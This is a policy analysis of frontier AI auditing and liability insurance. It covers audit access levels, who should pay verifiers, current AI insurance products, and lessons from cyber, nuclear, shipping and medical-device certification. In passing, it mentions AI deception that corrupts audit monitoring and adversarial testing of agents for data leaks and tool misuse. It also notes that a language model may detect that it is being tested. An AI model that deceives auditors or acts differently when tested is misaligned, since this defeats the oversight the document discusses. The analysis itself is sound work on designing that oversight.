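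An honest auditor can still miss a problem if the developer gives the auditor too little access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four levels of assurance, each requiring more access than the one before. The nonprofit AVERI led the work. The co-authors include Weil, Trout and a Fathom staff member, though they do not necessarily agree with all of it.

| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | What the audit could miss |
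|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model and a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Safety documents, decision records, staff interviews and closer access to key systems | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
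| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of cheating |

An underwriter who worries that managers override test results would need at least a level 2 audit, because a level 1 auditor mostly relies on the company's own account of how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

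They require someone other than the developer to pay only at level 3 and above. At level 2, auditors must avoid depending on one client for their revenue, and staff must wait before moving between auditors and developers. At level 1, auditors mainly have to disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer may therefore still pay for the audits that insurers could get soonest.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways of paying verifiers by the end of 2026, before the industry grew much larger. Their options include payment by insurers, by funds that regulators run, by business customers and through a levy on the industry. They consider insurers and regulators especially promising because both would benefit from accurate results, but they recommend no particular model because there is little evidence on how well each works.

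Even reducing an auditor's dependence on one client would be difficult with so few frontier developers. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the audit firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each. Auditors are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations dedicated to outside safety evaluations of frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time staff. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms were working at fewer than 500 plants, but if only three or four firms could audit a frontier developer, a regulator would find it hard to drop one for poor work.

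Developers can also influence auditors without paying them, because they currently decide which evaluators get access to their models. An evaluator that accepts no fee may still soften its criticism for fear of losing access. METR has acknowledged a similar risk. A rule that took away the developer's choice of auditor would therefore also need to guarantee access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst if a developer refuses access without a good reason. An insurer could adopt the same rule by stating in the policy that an unjustified refusal counts as a failed audit.

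### Comparing the possible payers

The table assumes that whoever pays the verifier also chooses it, although Gujarat has since separated the two.

| Payer | Who gains from leniency? | Who could detect it? | Who pays for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, and a verifier that wants the next contract | A regulator or insurer that repeats some of the tests | The developer, its insurer and the victims |
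| Insurer | The developer, and an insurer that wants to keep the client | The insurer, from claims or further tests | The insurer up to the policy limit, then the developer and the victims |
| Regulator | The developer, and officials under pressure not to delay a release | Courts, legislators or outside experts, if they can see the evidence | The developer, its insurer and the victims, but not the agency |
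| Pooled fund | The developer, and an auditor that wants to save effort | A second auditor that repeats some of the tests | The developer, its insurer and the victims, and the auditor if its pay depends on accuracy |

For ordinary losses, insurers have the strongest financial reason to want an accurate answer. But one insurer may have too little at stake to pay for a good audit by itself. Suppose it provides $25 million of cover, and a loss would use up the whole amount. If it mistakes a developer with a 6% yearly chance of a loss for one with a 2% chance, it underestimates its expected payments by $1 million a year, about the minimum price of a level 2 audit. Twelve such insurers, covering $300 million together, would underestimate their combined expected payments by $12 million a year. Each would prefer that another insurer buy the audit, so they would do better to share the cost.

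A regulator is better placed than insurers to choose the tests for catastrophic risks because it does not need to win clients and can consider harm far above any policy limit. But political pressure can make officials lenient, and insurers cannot use the test results if the regulator keeps them secret.

A pooled fund would be closest to the system in Gujarat. Suppose five developers each pay $1.2 million a year into a fund. The administrator assigns each developer an auditor at random and pays the auditor $1 million. It spends the other $200,000 on a second firm, which repeats a fifth of the tests without telling the auditor in advance which ones. The developers cover the whole $6 million cost, but none of them can shop for a lenient auditor or bargain down the fee.

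The fund's administrator would lose nothing if a developer caused an accident, so it might let the tests go out of date. Insurers have a reason to prevent that, and could help choose the tests in return for the full audit reports. The administrator could also pay auditors a bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat. Because there are only five developers and few serious accidents, it would have to base the bonus on how closely auditors' individual test results matched the second firm's, rather than on which developers later caused harm.

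## How insurance policies use compliance evidence today

Some insurers already ask for evidence about the AI systems they cover, although who should choose the auditor is still unsettled. Their customers are mostly businesses that sell or use AI products. The highest published limit among the specialist policies is $50 million, one-sixth of the largest figure reported for OpenAI's cover.

| Product | Who it insures | Evidence the seller asks for | What the evidence affects | Who checks it |
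|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Companies with AI agents | Certification under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 | Eligibility, and possibly price | AIUC tests the agent, and an outside auditor reviews documents |
| Armilla | Companies that could face lawsuits over AI errors | ISO/IEC 42001 evidence and a technical evaluation | Possibly price and terms; measured performance also affects payment | A certifier, and Armilla |
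| Munich Re's aiSure | Companies with one defined AI system | A measured accuracy or error rate | Payment | Munich Re, at least in one known case |
| AXA XL's endorsement | Companies that build their own generative AI | None mentioned | Nothing stated | Nobody stated |
| QBE's endorsement | Buyers of its cyber insurance | None mentioned | Nothing stated | Nobody stated |
| Beazley's AI questions | Businesses that apply for cover | Answers about AI governance | Eligibility | Nobody stated |

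### AIUC and its own standard

Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that employs Trout, both certifies and insures AI agents. An agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as answering customers' calls or issuing refunds, with little supervision. ElevenLabs, a policyholder that makes voice agents, says its cover depends on AIUC-1 certification, for which its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories.

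According to the Cloud Security Alliance, certification starts with AIUC helping the company fix gaps in its policies and safeguards. AIUC then attacks the working system to see whether it leaks data, invents facts or misuses its tools. An auditor then reviews the evidence, a service BSI offers in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The certificate lasts 12 months, and Fin, a certified vendor, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that technical tests are at most three months apart. If an update breaks a safeguard at a random time, the next test is about six weeks away on average with quarterly testing, compared with six months with yearly testing.

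A promotional profile by Why You Should Join says that AIUC won't insure companies with riskier systems until they fix those systems, and that safer systems get better terms. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist was more cautious, telling Fortune (2025) that systems that pass could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out several weaknesses in the certification. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which of its products to submit. The company also chooses its auditor from firms that AIUC has accredited. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the conflict of interest at credit-rating agencies.

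AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear losses on the agents it certifies. Weil makes the same argument for letting insurers do the checking, and AIUC is the closest thing to a working example. The argument is stronger the more of each claim AIUC pays itself. If other insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC could gain customers now by certifying weak systems and pay only a small part of the cost later.

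### Armilla and Munich Re

Armilla arranges AI liability cover of up to $25 million on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Armilla's *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025) announces a partnership with the certifier A-LIGN. A-LIGN assesses how a company governs its AI, and Armilla considers the result together with its own evaluation of how the system performs. Companies that A-LIGN assesses may qualify for better terms, which suggests that a certificate helps an applicant but isn't required.

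The combination makes sense because an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines an organisation's procedures, while Armilla examines the product. It is also good business for both partners, since a certificate that leads to cheaper insurance is easier to sell.

Armilla's evaluation of a chatbot can also affect whether a later claim is paid. According to The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, the cover applies if a chatbot performs significantly below expectations. Armilla gave the example of Air Canada, which had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. The policy would have paid if the chatbot's performance had dropped far enough. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of answers wrong when Armilla first tests it, and a customer later sues over a wrong answer. If the error rate is still 5%, the insurer could argue that the chatbot's performance has not fallen below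 expectations, even though the customer was harmed.

Munich Re has sold an AI insurance policy called aiSure since 2018. CSIS reports that the insurer and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for one use of an AI system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and then insured it in this way.

Under such a policy, nobody has to prove that the developer was careless, which avoids most of the difficulties with verifying care. The parties still have to agree on how to measure the error rate. Suppose the policy pays if errors exceed 5%, and the true rate is 4%. If they check 200 decisions, bad luck alone will trigger a payment about 18% of the time. If they check 1,000, the chance of a payment falls to about 5%. The policy also needs to name who decides whether each decision was wrong, because a developer that gets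 paid for errors has a reason to find them.

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) accept that performance guarantees can work in narrow areas where companies have used AI for some time, but doubt that they help with the wider safety risks that liability insurance would have to cover. An error rate can describe a mortgage tool, which makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, but no single error rate can describe a frontier model that writes software, gives medical advice and talks to lonely teenagers.

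### Cover for fines under the AI Act

AXA XL and QBE each sell an endorsement, an addition to a standard policy, that covers the consequences of breaking AI laws. AXA XL's *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect* is for businesses that build their own generative AI. According to CSIS, companies that only use services such as ChatGPT cannot claim under it. The endorsement covers tampering with training data, use of other people's material without permission, and regulatory violations, which Insurtech Insights' *AXA XL Introduces New Cyber Coverage for Gen AI Risks* describes as liability for failing to comply with the EU's AI Act. AXA XL's product sheet does not list any proof of compliance that a buyer has to supply.

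QBE announced its endorsement in July 2025. According to QBE (2025), the endorsement pays fines, penalties and defence costs under new AI rules, and QBE's *Insuring the Emerging AI Regulatory Landscape* describes it the same way. Neither source supports the report that QBE requires customers to prove they comply with the AI Act. QBE notes that the policy wording governs the cover, so such a condition could still appear there.

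When an insurer pays a company's fines, the company can have less reason to be careful. In an earlier invented example, authorities found a breach at 2% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones each year. If the fine is $1 million, being careful saves an uninsured developer $80,000 a year in expected fines. An insurer that pays the fine and charges everyone the same premium removes that saving. Partly for this reason, some countries and American states do not let insurers pay regulatory fines.

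Insurers may be about to limit this cover. In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that QBE and Beazley were introducing sub-limits (lower caps within a policy) for certain AI losses. According to Life Insurance International, these would limit payments to about 10% of the policy's value. Assured (2026) lists fines linked to AI misuse among the losses affected. A company with a $10 million policy could recover about $1 million of a fine, but the maximum fine for breaking the AI Act's high-risk rules is at least €15 million for a large company. Beazley told the newspaper that its changes were still in development and not in any active policy, and QBE denied that it was retreating from AI risks. A low cap would leave the company to pay most of a large fine itself, so it would keep most of its incentive to avoid one.

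### Questions without a published discount

CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, but it does not give the questions or indicate that Beazley checks the answers. Other insurers may follow. The broker Gallagher (2025) told clients to expect extra questionnaires about adversarial testing, approval procedures, plans for withdrawing a faulty version and reliance on other companies' models. Gallagher thought businesses with documents and logs to support their answers would look better at renewal. But one unnamed insurer told the broker NFP that it does not restrict AI risks and expects the AI Act to affect its business only slowly, as the EU's privacy law did.

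None of the six products has a published premium discount. Kvist and Armilla mention better terms without giving a figure, and the public descriptions of the other four do not mention a discount. The insurers may well negotiate lower prices privately with some customers, but a developer deciding whether to spend $2 million on testing cannot plan around a discount it has not seen.

### The blueprint from AIUC and its co-authors

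*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers could use much more evidence than this. It has 37 authors, but only Trout is responsible for the whole text. Many of the authors would gain if insurers followed the report's advice. Four work for AIUC, which sells both a standard and insurance of the kind the report recommends, although the report's conflict disclosure puts the number of AIUC employees at three. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, the audit organisation AVERI, and Fathom. One works at OpenAI and one at Anthropic.

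Under one proposal, insurers would replace the yearly questionnaire with repeated testing. The tests would measure how often an agent fails in its ordinary work and how much damage an attacker could make it do. For agents that work in teams, testers could corrupt one agent's output and check whether the others detect the error. Underwriters would also ask who manages AI risk at the company, what that person has the power to do, and how often staff override the agent. A company that failed an audit would get time to fix the faults, with the insurer's help, before it faced a higher premium or lost its cover.

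The insurer would use the test results to set the price. In simplified form, the proposed calculation multiplies the average cost of a failure by the chance of failure per use and the amount of use. The insurer would then adjust for the system's design, the industry, and the risk that many customers suffer the same failure at once, and add a profit margin.

Suppose an agent handles a million requests a year, and one in 50,000 causes a harmful failure that costs $10,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. A second agent that fails once in 25,000 requests has an expected loss of $400,000, so its developer should pay about twice the premium.

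An insurer would need a great many tests to tell these two agents apart. If both went through 5,835 realistic tests, the number ElevenLabs reports, the first would have an 89% chance of a perfect record and the second a 79% chance, so a perfect record would barely help the insurer work out which agent it was insuring. Testers can provoke more failures by attacking the agents, but the insurer then has to guess how often real customers will attack them. The method works best for frequent, low-cost failures, and insurers will soon have claims data on those anyway.

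Trout and colleagues rank AIUC-1 and three other standards by technical detail. To control invented answers, AIUC-1 prescribes specific filters and requires the agent to pass outside tests. ISO/IEC 42001 never mentions the problem and leaves the choice of checks to the organisation. The published texts support this comparison. However, a more detailed standard doesn't necessarily reduce losses, and no data on claims by AIUC-1 holders are public.

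AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. If a bank's customer-service agent runs on a frontier developer's model, the bank's certificate is evidence about the bank's filters and supervision, not about how the developer trained or tested the model.

### When policies exclude the developer's mistakes

Trout and colleagues want insurers of deployers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. Three developers supply over 80% of the market for business access to such models, so one fault could lead to many claims at once, and the exclusion protects the insurer from them. It also removes the insurer's reason to find out how careful the developer is, because the insurer no longer pays for the developer's mistakes.

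The deployer may not be able to recover the money from the developer either. CSIS, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at 12 months of the customer's fees. Suppose a clinic pays $50,000 a year for a model under the same cap, and a fault in the model leads to a $2 million judgment against the clinic. If the clinic's insurance policy also has the exclusion, the clinic would have to cover $1.95 million itself, and the injured patient would bear whatever the clinic could not pay.

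The exclusion would be hard to apply. To work out whether the model or the clinic's own software was at fault, an adjuster might have to rerun the request on the model alone, check the clinic's instructions to it and examine the records it retrieved. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers cannot enforce the exclusion unless policyholders keep the necessary logs.

They expect model developers to eventually supply insurers with data on policyholders, such as which version of a model a deployer uses, whether it has switched off the safety filters, and how often those filters block a request. Cloud providers already do something similar for cyber insurers. The data would be cheap and hard for the deployer to falsify. But the developer would be reporting on its own customers in disputes where its model might be at fault instead, so an insurer would want the right to have someone else inspect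 the data.

### The cyber-insurance record

Insurers have tried before to make policyholders safer when technology was changing fast. Schwarcz and Wolff describe a meeting that the US Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012 on how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from their claims which defences worked, give discounts to companies that used them, and update the list of those defences every year, much faster than Congress could. The market grew, but in Schwarcz and Wolff's account it helped companies pay for attacks and avoid liability for them, and did little to strengthen their defences.

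The questionnaire was part of the trouble. An applicant could truthfully state that it encrypted its data or required a second proof of identity at login (multi-factor authentication), but have encrypted the data badly or forgotten to turn on the extra login step for a few old accounts. An attacker needs only one such account, and finding those accounts would have required the technical inspections that clients and brokers resisted.

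Without good information about defences, most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this discouraged spending on security, because companies learned that better defences would not lower their premiums.

Insurers could still have learned from their own claims if they had recorded which defences each victim had in place. Sometimes they did not, because their lawyers wanted no evidence of negligence on file. This protected the client but left the insurer without information it needed to price later policies. Lawsuits were expensive enough to explain the lawyers' caution. In a 2015 survey by the Ponemon Institute, the average company that suffered a data breach spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying the people affected.

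Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to happen again with AI, and think some of it will be worse. They note that cyber insurers could at least agree that encryption and firewalls were sensible requirements. For AI, there is little agreement beyond broad ideas such as audits and adversarial testing.

They want governments to make companies report AI harms and carry out audits and tests now, without waiting for insurers to do it. Their main evidence is the delay in requiring companies to report cyber attacks. California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to disclose breaches of personal data, but Congress did not pass a general reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. They argue that if Congress had acted in 2002, everyone would know far more about which defences work, and cyber insurance would be better.

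The case for reporting is strong because no insurer can collect data on attacks that companies conceal from everyone. There is less reason to leave the choice of safeguards to regulators because, as Schwarcz and Wolff admit, regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require and will get some of them wrong.

### Whether better tools would change the record

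Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved, with continuous scans and a few agreed requirements, and that AI systems are easy to test directly. In the 2026 report, Trout and colleagues write that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% to companies with excellent security, which seems to contradict Schwarcz and Wolff's account that these insurers set prices by revenue and industry.

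Both could be right, because an insurer can set a basic price by revenue and industry and then discount it for good security. Whether the discount changes behaviour depends on its size. In the earlier example, an insurer that could not tell developers apart charged each $4 million a year, and taking care cost $2 million. A 25% discount would be worth $1 million, half of what the developer would have to spend to earn it. Even the largest difference that Trout and colleagues report for nuclear insurers, about 40%, would be worth only $1.6 million.

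Trout and colleagues also compare cyber insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the market grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They take this as a sign that insurers with stricter requirements suffered fewer claims. The evidence for that is weak because the comparison sorts insurers by loss ratio, so a gap would appear even if they differed only by luck, and a year of larger losses would widen it. An insurer can also lower its ratio without making any company safer, by charging more or turning risky customers away.

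More relevant evidence comes from a survey of German businesses, in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. Insurers' requirements may have helped, but, as with the certified workplaces, companies that buy insurance may already take security more seriously.

Direct testing is the most promising part of the reply because anyone with an account can attack a chatbot, whereas cyber insurers could rarely run a realistic attack on a customer's whole network. Frontier models are harder to test. Developers restrict access to some of their most capable models, so an insurer would need the developer's permission to test them. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers cannot evaluate frontier models at all under these conditions.

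Even with better tools, insurers would still face pressure to keep checks light. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers relax their requirements when they compete hard for customers, and that this happened before the surge in ransomware. They want reinsurers, which insure the insurers, and bodies such as the council that oversees Lloyd's to insist on minimum standards. They also support mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents. The two sides therefore agree that insurers will not do enough if left to compete, and differ mainly over whether the insurance industry can discipline itself or needs legislators to do it.

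### A false statement found after the attack

*Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022) shows what can happen when an insurer accepts a statement about security and checks it only after a loss. International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance, and its chief executive signed a form stating that the company used multi-factor authentication to protect important access to its systems. Travelers issued the policy in April 2022.

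Criminals attacked the company with ransomware the following month. Travelers investigated the claim and concluded that the extra login step protected only the company's firewall, not its servers. In July it sued in federal court to rescind the policy, arguing that it would not have issued the policy if it had known this. The company agreed to rescission in August, so no court decided whether the statement was false or whether the executive had misunderstood a technical question.

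The statement was in some ways ideal evidence to base a contract on, because it was specific, dated and signed, and Travelers could check it against the facts. But nobody checked it until May, so it did nothing to prevent the attack. An external scan might not have helped either, because the unprotected servers were inside the company's network.

Rescission treats a policy as though it had never existed. The insurer refunds the premium and owes nothing on any claim, even one with no connection to the false statement. In this case the policyholder lost cover for an attack on its own business, but if a liability policy were rescinded, much of the loss would fall on other people.

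Suppose a developer has $50 million of insurance cover and $20 million of its own, and a court awards its victims $60 million. With the policy in force, the insurer pays $50 million and the developer pays the other $10 million. If the insurer rescinds the policy because the developer lied about its tests, the developer pays its whole $20 million, which is $10 million more than it would have paid with cover, and goes bankrupt. The victims receive $40 million less than they are owed.

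Lawmakers have dealt with this problem in motor insurance. In many American states, an insurer cannot rescind a driver's compulsory cover after a crash to avoid paying the people the driver injured. It has to pay them and then try to recover the money from the driver. If frontier developers had to carry liability insurance, as Weil proposes, legislators could apply the same rule to them. Insurers could not then avoid victims' claims by proving that a developer's declaration was false, so they would have a much stronger reason to check it before selling the policy.

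## Past cases of regulators, certifiers and insurers relying on one another

In some older industries, insurers check a customer before selling a policy, or rely on someone else's check. Regulators, insurers or buyers have treated outside inspectors' approval of boilers, electrical goods, nuclear plants, ships and breast implants as evidence of care, with very different results.

| Case | Who inspected | Who saw the results | Who lost money after an error | What happened to safety |
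|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers in the US | Insurers' engineers | Owner, insurer and state | Insurer and owner | Explosions became rare |
| Electrical goods in the US | Underwriters Laboratories | Maker (buyers see only a mark) | Fire insurers and fire victims | Improved, for many reasons |
| Nuclear plants in the US | Regulator, industry peers and insurers | Peers' reports go to the operator and its property insurer | Operator and insurers, then all operators | Far fewer serious incidents, but one bad near miss |
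| The tanker *Erika* | A classification society that the owner paid | Owner, and insurer on request | Insurer up to a cap, an oil-industry fund, and later the society | Ship broke up weeks after a survey |
| PIP breast implants | A notified body that the maker paid | Maker | Patients, and later the certifier | Unapproved silicone stayed on sale for years |

### Boilers and electrical goods

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. The company had good reason to inspect strictly, because one explosion could cost it far more than many inspections. Many American states now let insurers' inspectors carry out legally required boiler inspections if the inspectors have passed an examination and hold a state commission. The state then relies on the insurer's report when it issues the certificate the owner needs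 to operate the boiler. Under most proposals for AI, insurers would instead rely on a report written for the government.

A boiler inspector directly examines the boiler that might explode. One common test is to fill it with water and raise the pressure above its working level. There is no equally simple test of whether a language model is safe, and a language model, unlike a boiler, may be able to detect that someone is testing it.

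Boiler explosions were common in the United States around 1900 and are now rare. Insurers were only partly responsible for the decline. Massachusetts passed boiler rules in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people, and engineers later published a national code. Electric motors also replaced many steam engines.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Weil recounts that the insurers wanted honest assessments of a dangerous new technology because they paid when buildings burned down. Sharing a laboratory also meant that no insurer had to pay alone for tests that benefited its competitors.

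Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. This explanation is incomplete, since a faulty heater can also burn down the neighbours' home. UL also makes unannounced visits to factories, and retailers and building inspectors can refuse products without a recognised mark. Payment by the manufacturer is less dangerous when other people can cheaply test the same product and refuse it. Outsiders would find it harder to check AI developers who paid their own verification organisations, especially on unreleased models.

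### Three sets of inspectors at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks whether plants obey federal rules, while INPO judges the plants against stricter standards that it writes with the industry. INPO describes its work in a national safety report from the NRC.

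INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A full peer review takes 18 to 25 experts, who watch the plant's staff handle simulated emergencies. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the operator's chief executive. INPO has about 375 staff, including people on loan from the industry, and 22 member companies.

Nuclear plant operators have told the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to send its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL reviews them for problems that could make a plant harder to insure. INPO says its results also affect members' insurance rates, but doesn't say by how much. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to fix serious problems, and a suspension would presumably concern NEIL.

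Members must keep INPO's reports confidential and avoid using them in lawsuits, because INPO thinks plant staff would otherwise be less frank. NEIL can therefore use a poor evaluation to set a plant's premium but would have trouble relying on it in court. Despite the confidentiality rule, if INPO discovers that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator has not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

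NEIL covers damage to the plants and the cost of cleaning them up. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) covers liability to the public, which is closer to an AI developer's liability. According to Trout, ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and sets each premium partly by an "Engineering Rating Factor" from those inspections. ANI's main liability policy has a single lifetime limit of $500 million per site. If an accident cost more than that, the operators of all the other reactors would have to contribute, so each operator has a financial stake in how its competitors run their plants. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total available for such an accident at more than $16 billion.

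### What NEIL can do when a plant breaks its rules

NEIL's contracts rely on rules that are easier to prove than an INPO score. Clark (2015) sent the regulator a copy of the 2014 property policy for the two-reactor South Texas Project in *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection*. The plant paid $4.785 million for a year's cover of up to $1.5 billion per accident.

The policy requires the plant to meet NEIL's minimum safety standards and lets NEIL inspect at any reasonable time. If NEIL learns of a breach, it can raise the premium or deductible by letter, and the increase normally takes effect on the 31st day. It can also suspend cover for the equipment concerned. The plant can still claim if it proves that the damage was unrelated to the breach.

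If equipment is in a dangerous condition, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) can ask the plant to take it out of service, and can suspend cover immediately if the plant refuses. NEIL can also suspend cover if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission orders a reactor to shut down. Such an order is a good contractual trigger for suspension because it has a date and neither the insurer nor the plant controls it.

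These penalties are less severe than rescission, which Travelers sought over a false statement about login security. NEIL's policy forbids arbitrators to order rescission. An AI insurer could adopt similar penalties. If a developer missed a required test, the insurer could raise the developer's premium after 30 days and refuse to cover the untested model until the developer ran the test. But suspending liability cover could leave injured people unpaid, so a liability insurer should raise the premium first.

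American nuclear plants have become much safer since the 1970s. Trout reports that critical safety incidents have fallen by more than 90% and gives insurers a good part of the credit. But it is impossible to separate the insurers' contribution from anyone else's, because every operator belongs to INPO and the NRC inspects every plant. INPO also reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

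Several inspectors can all miss the same problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) visited the plant. The NRC had also let the plant postpone a special inspection until that February.

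### Ships that must stay in class

Ship classification, like UL, began as a service for insurers. In 1760, customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed what became Lloyd's Register to grade the condition of ships they might insure. Shipowners now choose and pay a classification society, which inspects the hull and machinery against its own rules.

Most large ships get their liability insurance from mutual insurers called protection and indemnity clubs. A club typically requires a ship to stay "in class", which means that a classification society accepted by the club certifies that the ship meets the society's rules. The owner must report damage to the society, make the repairs it demands on time and let the club see the society's records. If the ship loses its class, the owner can lose cover. An insurer can use dated documents to prove whether the owner met these conditions,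 but how useful the conditions are depends on how well the society inspects ships.

The tanker *Erika* had valid class certificates when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, spilling about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had surveyed the ship weeks earlier. In 2008, a Paris court convicted RINA, the owner, the manager and the oil company Total of causing the pollution. It found that RINA had been careless in renewing the ship's certificate and had acted under commercial pressure. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

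An international convention capped the liability of the *Erika*'s owner, and therefore of its insurer, at about €12.8 million. The courts set damages at about €200 million. The insurer therefore stood to pay only about 6% of the damages, which gave it little reason to pay for its own thorough inspection. The conviction did penalize RINA for its mistake, but it came more than eight years after the spill.

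Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, European and Canadian port authorities publish a yearly ranking of the societies, based on how often inspectors detain ships for defects that the society should have caught. The largest societies usually do well. The ranking resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat because the shipowner does not choose who checks the work. However, port inspectors rarely examine the inside of ballast tanks, where the *Erika*'s corrosion was worst, so a society could rank well and still miss the most dangerous faults.

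### The certificate for PIP's implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. Its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, assessed the design of the implants and PIP's quality system. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel from an American supplier, but TÜV's certificate did not establish that PIP put this gel in the implants it sold.

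PIP filled most of its breast implants with a gel that it made from industrial silicone, which was cheaper than the approved gel. Its certifier, TÜV, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, so staff had time to hide the evidence. TÜV did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records. Those records could have exposed the fraud, because PIP bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures. PIP went bankrupt, and its founder went to prison for fraud.

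PIP's liability insurer, Allianz, asked the French courts to annul the policy because PIP had lied about its product. The courts refused, but the policy covered only harm in France, and PIP had exported most of its implants. In June 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's general ban on nationality discrimination did not apply to the policy's limit to France, so a patient in Germany could get nothing from Allianz.

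Many victims sued TÜV instead. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, but must act if it has evidence that a product may break the rules. The court left the question of when a careless certifier owes patients compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but ruled in another case in 2020 that a notified body could be liable to patients. French appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found TÜV negligent in 2021.

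EU law now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. An insurer that relies on an AI developer's certificate could ask for similar but more frequent visits. It could also compare records that the developer would find hard to falsify consistently. For example, if a developer reports 10,000 hours of safety testing on a model, its computing bills and staff timesheets should roughly match that figure.

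### Trout's account of when insurance reduces harm

Trout calls it a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. Whether this happens depends on how bad a firm's incentives were before it bought insurance and how hard the insurer works to improve them.

If a firm already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only weaken its incentives. Insurers can improve matters when a firm takes too little care, as Trout thinks frontier developers do. Trout attributes this to the competitive race, the limit that bankruptcy puts on developers' losses, the prospect of a government rescue, and young companies' habit of ignoring rare dangers. Insurers are more likely to work on reducing a firm's risks when they cover a few large customers for large losses, when they specialise in one industry, and when it is clear who is liable. Industry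 insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

Trout expects mutual insurers to do best. Their policyholders keep the savings from preventing accidents and can put pressure on careless members. A single insurer for the whole industry also has more reason to pay for safety research, because no competing insurer can use the results to undercut it.

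Some evidence from other kinds of insurance supports this. Trout cites studies in which cover for frequent, minor pollution did little good or made firms more careless, while cover for catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, reduced accidents. In another study, safer American drivers were more likely to let an insurer monitor them, and monitoring then made them 30% safer still. These two effects, attracting safer customers and changing their behaviour, are hard to separate in studies of certified workplaces.

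The nuclear industry fits Trout's account well because it has a few large operators, a potential for catastrophe, specialised insurers and a law that concentrates liability on operators. But it also has a powerful regulator, and the public fears accidents. Either could explain much of the improvement.

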